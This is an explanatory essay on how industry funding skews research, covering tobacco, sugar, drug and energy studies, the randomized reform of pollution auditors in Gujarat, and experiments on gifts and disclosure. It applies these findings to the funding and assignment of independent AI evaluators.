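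Lawyers have compared the climate lawsuits with the tobacco cases, which ended in a $206 billion settlement in 1998. But proving what a company's scientists knew doesn't guarantee a win in court. Exxon won a 2019 case in which New York State accused it of misleading investors about the costs of climate change, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

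### Which methods need a dishonest scientist

An industry can skew research by influencing which questions are studied, even if the researchers are honest. The 2015 study by Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt describes how the sugar industry influenced a US government programme against tooth decay that began in 1971. The industry had accepted by 1950 that sugar damages teeth. It paid for research on enzymes to break up plaque and on a vaccine against decay, either of which would have let people go on eating as much sugar as before. It also sent the government's dental research institute a report on what to study, and 78% of the report went into the institute's call for research proposals. The programme left out research that could have hurt sugar sales, though a dentist who won a grant to work on plaque had no reason to do poor work.

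Companies also fund research that distracts from the harm their products cause. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, cite tobacco companies' support for research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer and Coca-Cola's funding of studies that link obesity to lack of exercise. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and exercise is good for people, so these studies mislead only when they draw attention away from a more important cause.

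They also describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and leaves them alone. The funding helps those scientists publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads even if none of them changes a result to please a sponsor. The Harvard review looks like a good example, at least as the historians describe it.

Someone has to decide to withhold results, but often it is not the scientist. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a researcher at the cigarette company Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory. He was bound by a confidentiality agreement and did not tell Congress about the work until 1994.

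One sugar case is more ambiguous. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes an experiment that the industry's research foundation funded in Birmingham, England, between 1968 and 1970. Early results suggested that gut bacteria helped sugar raise levels of certain blood fats in rats. The foundation stopped funding the work before it was complete, and the results were never published. The Sugar Association has said that the project was late and over budget. Those problems and the early results could both have led the foundation to stop, since a sponsor may be less patient with a late project when it dislikes the findings.

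Companies that use funded experts in public debate don't always need them to be dishonest. An expert who sincerely doubts that a product is harmful can testify truthfully for the company that sells it. But if the expert hides the payment, the audience can't take it into account, even if every statement is true.

Ghostwriting needs more help from the expert, who must agree to lend a name to the company's work. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008), the company secretly wrote two reports, published in 1983 and 1986, which concluded that banning cigarette advertisements hardly reduced smoking. A marketing professor appeared as their editor, and the industry's trade association helped arrange for him to present the findings to the US Congress.

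From the 1970s, tobacco companies treated the issue of second-hand smoke much as they had treated smoking itself in the 1950s, according to the European Environment Agency. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how a Philip Morris strategy known as "sand in the gears" later delayed the US environmental regulator's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. The delay came from political and administrative pressure and didn't depend on any scientist falsifying data. Glantz took part in the scientific dispute he describes, so he isn't a neutral historian of it.

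For AI safety, the methods that work through honest people are more worrying because the usual safeguards don't catch them. OpenAI's child-safety grants, for example, leave researchers in control of their conclusions, but such terms can't stop anyone from quoting sound results selectively. Some researchers argue that technology companies already use methods like these.

### How far the documents reach

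The files are strong evidence of what particular companies intended, but weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Lawyers searched tens of millions of tobacco pages for the ones that would help them win, and historians write about the most revealing ones. A company that funded research for decades without interfering would give people little reason to sue it or study its letters.

Internal documents can also understate misconduct. Firms that nobody has sued can keep their files closed, and careful managers may not write down instructions to skew research. The absence of damaging memos is therefore only weak evidence of good conduct, particularly in a young industry.

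The sugar and oil cases broaden the evidence a little, because their documents came mainly from university archives, journalists and Exxon itself. But the cases aren't fully independent. Glantz helped to analyse both the tobacco files and the sugar letters, and a researcher who has spent years studying cigarette companies may see their tactics in letters that a historian of nutrition would read as routine. Johns and Oppenheimer make a related complaint that the letters give only a narrow view of one industry, when dairy companies, charities and governments were also paying for research.

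A memo can also exaggerate its writer's success. Hickson had an incentive to tell his colleagues that the foundation's money was well spent, and public relations firms need to impress their clients. To find out how often funding is associated with different results, researchers have to compare many funded and unfunded studies.

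## Whether industry-funded studies reach different results

Researchers have compared industry-funded studies with other studies in tobacco, food, drugs and energy. They usually collect the published work on a topic, sort it by who paid, and count how often each group reached a conclusion that suited the industry. In all four fields, work with industry funding or ties was more likely to favour the industry. But companies may also fund different kinds of studies than universities do, so part of the gap could exist even if nobody had distorted the research. Researchers have come close to separating these two explanations only in drug research.

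### Reviews of second-hand smoke

The widest gap is in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles summarize existing research, so the reviewers could all draw on much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

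Reviews linked to the tobacco industry were about seven times more likely than other reviews to find no harm (94% versus 13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is an odds ratio. The sevenfold figure is a risk ratio, which divides one proportion by the other. An odds ratio divides the odds of finding no harm, which were 29 to 2 for industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, and these counts give 94. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio can be far larger than the risk ratio.

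The odds ratio fell from 94 to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. None of these factors explained the gap between industry-linked reviews and the others. The adjusted ratio's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 16 to 477. The interval is wide because only two industry-linked reviews went against the industry. If a third had done so, the unadjusted ratio would have been 61 instead of 94.

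Industry could have produced this gap by choosing whom to fund, so the gap doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Readers of the literature would have encountered it either way, and they couldn't easily have allowed for it because three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had funded them.

Tobacco is also unusual because we know that second-hand smoke causes disease, so we know which group was wrong. In most other fields, a gap between industry-funded and independent studies doesn't show which are closer to the truth.

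### Research on milk, juice and soft drinks

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) looked at 206 articles from 1999 to 2003 on the health effects of drinks. Only 111 named a funder. Of these, 24 had only industry funding and 52 had none. The main comparison excluded the rest, which had mixed funding.

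The researchers also took care not to let their own suspicions affect the count. Two of them judged each article's conclusion from text without titles or authors' names, while a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. This precaution was worth taking because the third researcher worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that often criticises food companies.

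In the study by Lesser and colleagues, the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times higher for the industry-funded articles (interval 1.3 to 45.7). When they counted neutral conclusions with the favourable ones, the odds ratio was 6.2 (1.2 to 31.9). Both figures are adjusted for the year, the type of drink and the authors' possible conflicts of interest. The intervals are wide and their lower ends are close to 1, so the study gives decent evidence of a gap but hardly any idea of its size.

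The clearest result comes from the 35 experiments, which exposed people or human tissue to a drink or something in it. In a commentary on the study, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, Katan (2007) reports that none of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, while seven of the other 19 did.

Lesser and colleagues couldn't compare the quality of the studies because the methods varied too much. They also noticed that every article with only industry funding was about a product in which the sponsor had a stake. A dairy group might pay for a study of whether milk strengthens bones and leave others to study whether whole milk raises cholesterol. Both studies could be sound, but the dairy group's would still be more likely to produce a result that favors the dairy industry.

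Scientists who take no industry money also have biases. Lesser and colleagues reply that these personal biases tend to cancel out across a large field, because some scientists build careers by defending a theory and others by refuting it, whereas commercial money always pushes in the same direction. This argument is good when a field has real disagreement, but weaker when most of its independent researchers share a view.

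A later paper, *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, found a similar pattern in food research generally, using articles from ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6% of the articles with industry involvement and in 9.7% of a random sample of the others. The share of unfavourable findings was about the same in both groups, so the other articles were mostly different in having more neutral findings. Many of those neutral articles may have been on subjects of no interest to food companies.

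### Drug and device trials

There is much more evidence on medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

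Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The risk ratio for a favourable overall conclusion was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). For side effects it was 1.37, but that estimate came from only four papers, and its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is compatible with a difference in either direction. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate on whether products worked, low on conclusions and very low on side effects.

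The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). If 90% of independent papers had conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored papers would. Some of the tilt toward sponsors is therefore in how the conclusions are worded, and readers can catch it by checking them against the results.

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, asked whether drug trials have different outcomes when the researchers themselves receive money from the drug's maker, for example as consultants, speakers or shareholders. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and searched for financial ties held by the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. In 132 of the trials, at least one of these authors had a tie. The search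 also found 34 researchers with ties they hadn't declared in the paper, although all of them had been given the chance to do so.

Ahn and colleagues counted a trial as positive if its results supported its main hypothesis about the drug. Of the trials with a financial tie, 78% were positive, compared with 52% of those without, an odds ratio of 3.2 (1.7 to 6.1). The odds ratio was 3.6 (1.7 to 7.7) after they adjusted for whether industry had funded the trial, and 3.4 (1.4 to 7.9) after they also adjusted for the trial's size, phase, speciality, country, design, registration and type of outcome.

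In *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, Lundh and Bero (2017) write that earlier research on authors' financial ties had conflicting results, partly because authors with ties often run trials that industry also funds. In this sample, 84% of industry-funded trials had an author with a tie, compared with 31% of the rest. Lundh was surprised that industry funding no longer made a difference once the analysis included personal ties, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators financial ties come under close scrutiny*. Perhaps companies influence trials mainly through the people they pay. Or the two kinds of money may overlap so much that their effects can't be separated in a sample of 195 trials, although Ahn and colleagues tested for this problem and didn't find it.

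The study also doesn't show whether the financial ties or the favorable results came first. A company would naturally hire the experts who know its drug best and think most highly of it, and it might hire more of them after promising early results. About 10% of the researchers owned shares in the drug's maker, but the analysis groups them with researchers who had received a speaking fee or a flight to a conference, so it can't show whether shares influence results more than fees do.

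There is some direct evidence that researchers give in to funders. In a 2002 survey cited by Ahn and colleagues, 15.5% of 3,247 scientists admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source. The question covered all funding sources, so some of the pressure may have come from governments and charities rather than companies.

Newer work has added an exception to these findings but hasn't overturned them. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. The sample was probably too small to settle much. If conflicts of interest raised the share of favourable results from 50% to 64%, and half the trials had them, a study of 178 trials would miss the difference slightly more often than it found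 it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still cites a study of 190 trial papers in which authors' conflicts of interest were associated with more positive results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is another case where an odds ratio can make a difference, here 12 percentage points, look larger than it is. The table lists these unadjusted figures alongside the other comparisons.

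| Comparison | Favourable, closer to industry | Favourable, other group | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of second-hand smoke (Barnes and Bero) | 94% | 13% | 7.0 | 94 |
| Drinks experiments, favourable or neutral (Lesser and colleagues) | 100% | 63% | 1.6 | No finite value |
| Drug trials, by researchers' ties (Ahn and colleagues) | 78% | 52% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Most-cited trials, industry-only or mixed funding | 92% | 80% | 1.15 | 2.9 |

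The odds ratios in the last two rows are nearly the same, but one corresponds to a gap of 26 percentage points and the other to a gap of 12. Heavily cited trials are also unrepresentative, since doctors have less reason to cite a trial of a drug that failed.

### Why well-run trials can favour the sponsor

Surprisingly, sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as the others on standard quality checks. Lundh's team found no difference in whether trials assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out or whether reports left out planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better (risk ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50) on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

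Such checks show whether a trial reliably answers the question it was designed to test, but a sponsor can choose a question that it expects to have a favorable answer.

The simplest way for a company to get a favorable result is to compare its drug with a weak alternative. A new painkiller may work clearly better than a sugar pill but no better than the best painkiller on the market, and a company that runs only the first trial can truthfully advertise a success. The dose of a rival drug also affects the comparison. The new drug looks more effective if the rival's dose is too low, and looks like it has milder side effects if the dose is too high.

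*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looks at 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another drug. The conclusion favoured the drug being tested in 49% of trials and the comparison drug in only 15%. Whoever designs a trial seems to have a considerable advantage. Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the writing.

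The choice of patients also matters. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. An independent review in 1996 found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed and that even keen supporters of the herb didn't expect it to help them. Both findings could be right, but a newspaper reader would have thought the remedy had been debunked.

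A company can also choose which outcomes a trial measures. Almost all the statin trials measured only surrogate outcomes, stand-ins such as cholesterol levels, and a drug can improve those without preventing many heart attacks. The drug company Merck ran a trial comparing its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, with the stated aim of showing that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. Merck's chief scientist described it as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the main guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to disclose conflicts of interest partly because this helps readers judge the choice of comparison drug and spot selective reporting.

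Finally, a sponsor can run a fair trial and not publish it. Suppose a company tests its antidepressant against a placebo in eight trials, and the drug truly helps two more patients in every hundred. Chance makes the trials differ, and the extra patients helped per hundred are:

−4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8

The average across all the trials is 2, which is the drug's true benefit. If the company publishes only the five trials in which its drug did better, the published average is 4.4, more than double that. Nobody has altered any numbers, and a reviewer who checked all five papers would find nothing wrong with them.

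Larger trials leave less room for this. With four times as many patients in each trial, the differences due to chance would be about half as big, and the results might be:

−1, 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 5

The true average is still 2, but the company would now publish six trials with an average of 2.8. Withholding results therefore distorts the published average most in fields with small, noisy studies. Reading the published papers more carefully doesn't help much, because readers need a list of all the trials that were started.

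### The objection that sponsors back better drugs

Companies may be good at choosing what to test. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to a figure Oostrom cites, so a company has a strong reason to drop a weak drug before that point. A university team may be freer to test a drug that is less likely to work. If 70% of company trials succeed, and only 50% of university trials do because they test riskier ideas, the risk ratio is 1.4 without any bias, which is higher than the 1.27 that Cochrane found.

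This is confounding by choice of product. Adjusting for a trial's size or design doesn't remove it, since two trials with the same design can test very different drugs.

Oostrom, an economist, avoided the problem by comparing trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of three trials with other funding. Wyeth's confidence in Effexor can't explain that difference, because all 17 trials tested the same drug.

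Three trials are too few to prove anything, so Oostrom gathered as many such comparisons as possible. The main sample has 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. For antipsychotics, it was the average improvement on a symptom scale.

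Paroxetine, an antidepressant that companies and others have both tested against a placebo, shows the method:

| Who funded the trial | Improved on paroxetine | Improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its maker or marketer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Others | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The effect of sponsorship in this case is 14 percentage points (16 minus 2). Of 42 such comparisons in the sample, 31 favoured the sponsored drug.

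To combine them, Oostrom estimated this equation:

y = α + β × sponsored + γ × X + G + ε

Here y is how well a drug did compared with the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. "Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer was involved and 0 if not, and β is the effect of that involvement. X stands for the decade of publication and the symptom scale. G is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, so trials of paroxetine against a placebo are compared only with each other. α is a constant, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

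Oostrom estimated the sponsorship effect, β, at 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results typically vary), with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over its comparison, which was 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in their trial, on a base of 39%.

The objection is partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs than universities and governments did. They also chose weaker drugs to compare them against, by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded trials mixes both differences with any bias, and Oostrom's effect is the gap that remains after removing them.

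When Oostrom used only pairings in which every trial had industry funding, the effect was 0.25, compared with 0.16 for pairings in which some trials had none. Each company's drug tended to do better in that company's trials. This makes the objection even harder to sustain, because good judgement can't explain the pattern when two rival drugs can't each be better than the other.

Sponsors were not assigned at random, though, and sponsored trials ran about four years earlier in a drug's life than the others. A drug may win approval partly because of lucky early results, in which case later trials would look worse whoever paid for them. Adjusting for time since approval reduced the effect to 0.14, and excluding trials from before approval reduced it to 0.15. Such luck may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

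The effect was clear for antidepressants (0.22) and uncertain for antipsychotics (0.09), which made up only a quarter of the sample. The effect also shrank to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, as one would expect if companies mostly withheld small trials with bad results.

### How much of the gap comes from unpublished trials

Oostrom tested whether the effect arose because sponsors designed their trials differently. The effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.16 after adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. In another test, these features explained about 4% of the effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%. Design could therefore explain much more than 4%, especially through features Oostrom couldn't measure, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

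Selective publication seems to matter more. Oostrom had data on 77 trials that were never published. When a sponsored drug did one standard deviation better, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For drugs without sponsorship, the increase was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the sample reduced the effect of sponsorship by about 20%, but there must be many more that nobody has found. Oostrom's data had results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If only one trial in four has been found, and the missing ones resemble the 77, the effect would fall by about 90%.

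The 90% figure depends heavily on that resemblance, since each of the 77 trials represents 19. Some registered trials may also have stopped early and had no results to hide. The first 20% comes from known trials, and the rest is an informed guess that Oostrom describes as a rough calculation. Still, the guess is consistent with the decline in the effect among trials published after 2005, when leading journals began to require advance registration.

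This also largely explains Cochrane's puzzle. If most of the bias lies in which trials get published, checks on published trials will mostly find no problems.

Sponsorship may also have a larger effect when more is at stake. The effect tended to be larger for drugs that were the first of their kind and for drugs that went on to sell well, although the link with sales falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.057). Makers of best-selling drugs might have had more reason to hide bad results, or hiding bad results might have helped the drugs sell. Oostrom estimates that without sponsorship effects, regulators judging drugs in the same way would have approved 70% of them instead of 77%, a difference of two drugs in this sample.

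### Comparing the four fields

The strongest evidence that funding changes what readers see comes from drug research, which has thousands of trials with similar designs. Oostrom's comparison addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, and it comes from outside the small group of researchers who produced much of the earlier work. Lisa Bero, for example, co-wrote the tobacco study, the Cochrane review and the editorial on Ahn's paper. This overlap is no reason to doubt any of them, but they are less independent of one another than they look.

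The evidence on tobacco is the second strongest. The gap between industry-funded and other studies is far larger than in medicine, and the companies' own files show that they wanted it. But the main comparison rests on a single set of 106 reviews, and it can't show whether the companies hired people who were already sceptics or turned them into sceptics. The evidence on food is considerably weaker, because the samples are small, the confidence intervals are very wide, and there is a strong chance that companies and universities were studying different questions.

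Energy has the weakest evidence of the four. University energy centres publish reports recommending energy policies, and some of them take large gifts from oil and gas companies. In 2022 Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp published a study of about 1,700 reports from centres at 26 universities. They used software to score how positive or negative the language was about different energy sources, across more than a million sentences. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres that depended less on such funding were more neutral about gas and more favourable towards solar and hydroelectric power.

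Comparing each centre's tone on gas with its tone on renewables is sensible, because some people write more positively than others about everything. But tone is a rough measure. "Gas demand grew strongly and supplies remained secure" sounds positive but may only describe last year, and a centre could recommend a tax on gas in neutral language.

There is also no equivalent of Oostrom's repeated trials. Gas companies may give to centres that already see gas as a useful step away from coal, or to universities in gas-producing regions, where staff might hold that view without any gift. A stronger test would follow centres before and after a large donation and compare them with centres that received nothing over the same years.

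Nobody can say what the right tone would be for writing about gas. It produces less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, but methane leaks can cancel much of the benefit, so experts can disagree in good faith about how favourably to describe it. Drug trials have a clearer measure, such as whether a patient's depression score halves. An energy centre chooses what to write about, which comparisons to make and how much to stress each drawback. If a funder influenced those choices, there would be no unpublished trial to reveal it. Much writing on AI policy involves the same kind of choices, which is one reason to take the energy study seriously despite its weaknesses.

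## Experiments and reforms that changed who pays or what is disclosed

Comparisons of funded and unfunded research always leave some doubt about the effect of funding, because sponsors choose whom to pay. Randomly assigning who pays whom can remove that doubt. The best experiment of this kind involved pollution auditors in India. The companies they inspected usually hired them, which is much the same problem that some third-party AI evaluators have.

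### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant used to choose an audit firm and pay it directly. By 2009 the state's pollution board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

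Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants they judged eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 of them to the new system for two years, while 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

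- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

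Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know their readings might be repeated. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
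| Engineers' dust and soot readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system eliminated most of the false reports but not all, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

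Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more violations when the plant hadn't hired it, so the result isn't explained by better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board rarely cut off a plant's electricity unless its pollution was many times the limit. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the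 old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat readings together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment doesn't prove that pooled payment works by itself. They doubt that any of these would have achieved much alone, because an auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money, and one who was checked but not randomly assigned would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had their work checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too. These results hint at the effects of individual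 parts, but the researchers didn't randomise either change.

Gujarat's pollution board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. This version kept the random assignment of auditors, the fixed fee and rechecks by academics. Plants pay for their own audits, but software chooses the auditor and they can't negotiate the price.

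India's national audit rules of 2025 may turn out weaker. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for choosing auditors at random. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Almost half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so even an accurate report might not lead to a penalty.

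### What assigning AI evaluators would require

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, companies would pay into a pool and a public body would assign an evaluator to each new model. A second team would repeat some of the tests without warning. If the companies had combined yearly revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million a year. The levy would raise less if sales fell, but a drop in share prices alone wouldn't affect it.

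Gujarat's board could order a plant to accept an auditor, but no AI regulator routinely does this. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can do so when a company's own information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks, but it doesn't assign an evaluator to every new model.

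The Gujarat researchers could also draw on 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer groups can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, and they need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields such as finance, and longer assignments would make sense for AI testing too.

AI tests are also harder to repeat than chimney tests, where two engineers who sample the same chimney within two weeks should get similar numbers if the plant runs normally. Two honest teams testing the same AI model may disagree because one wrote better instructions or allowed more attempts. To check the first team's result, the second would need the same version of the model and a full record of the first team's method. A bonus for accuracy would be unfair without an agreed way to decide which team was right.

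A less drastic option is to let the people who rely on the result pay for it. A study cited by Duflo's team compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Insurers or large customers could pay for AI evaluations in the same way, but they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

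Gujarat's auditors also often invented numbers, a much cruder fault than lenient judgement. If AI evaluators mostly measure honestly but interpret the results slightly too leniently, a new payment system would have less to correct.

### Gifts and one-sided judgement

People can favour whoever pays them even when they have nothing more to gain. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) showed this in a laboratory game with students in Munich. A decision maker earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens for choosing one of two products for a client. The products were simple lotteries whose prizes went to the client, and the producer of the chosen one earned 16 tokens. Before seeing the products, one producer could give the decision maker a gift worth two tokens. Everyone was anonymous and had new partners in each round, and the producers never learned which product the decision maker chose.

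When gifts were impossible, decision makers chose that producer's product 34% of the time, almost exactly as often as clients said they would have chosen it. After a gift, they chose it 68% of the time. When the product was clearly worse, almost half chose it after a gift, compared with under 10% otherwise. When the producer could have given a gift but didn't, they chose its product 21% of the time, so decision makers also punished producers who gave nothing.

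The participants knew why producers gave gifts, and afterwards they estimated quite accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted. However, they thought gifts influenced other people more than themselves. When they bought for themselves, a gift had no effect if the giver's product was much worse, so they favored gift-givers mainly when spending someone else's money.

Telling the client about the gift and the choice barely helped, since decision makers still favoured the giver 65% of the time. When the giver's product was clearly worse, the share fell from 50% to 25%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Tripling the gift reduced how often decision makers favoured the giver to 50%, perhaps because they had come to expect the gift or because it looked more like a bribe. Limiting the size of gifts might therefore achieve little.

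Giving decision makers a share of the client's profit worked better, but only about a quarter of clients offered a share, and decision makers treated the others even worse than before. The gift's effect disappeared when the giver's product was much worse. The American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), which describes the published version of the study with 740 students, reports Klaus Schmidt's view that gifts should be abolished in some fields.

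AI companies can offer evaluators free computing credits, early access to a model or a trip to a conference. Evaluators can't refuse access to a model, because testing requires it. The remedy that worked best in the laboratory is hard to copy here, since the "client" is the public, which neither hires the evaluator nor has profits to share. The laboratory setting also lacked some things that could counteract the influence of such offers, such as a professional reputation and colleagues who check the work.

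Financial auditors similarly tend to favour the companies that hire them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company they were judging had hired them, and the other half imagined that a different company had. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. No real client was paying the auditors, so imagining the relationship was apparently enough to bias their judgement.

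In another of their experiments, students played auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then privately estimated the company's value and earned money for coming close to impartial experts' valuation. The sellers' auditors still gave higher values than the buyers' auditors. If they had been lying to please a client, they should have stopped once they were paid for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their own estimates.

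The Gujarat results suggest that Bazerman and colleagues were too gloomy in concluding that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The same firms became much more honest under different terms. But while auditors who invent readings know they are false and can stop, a bonus for honesty may not change the judgment of those who sincerely see an ambiguous case the client's way. AI evaluators would probably benefit more from agreeing beforehand on what counts as a dangerous result, which leaves less to interpret. They could also have a model's answers scored by someone who doesn't know which company made the model.

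### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

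Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, and found evidence for both. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel morally free to push harder because the listener has been warned. Disclosure did less harm when people could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

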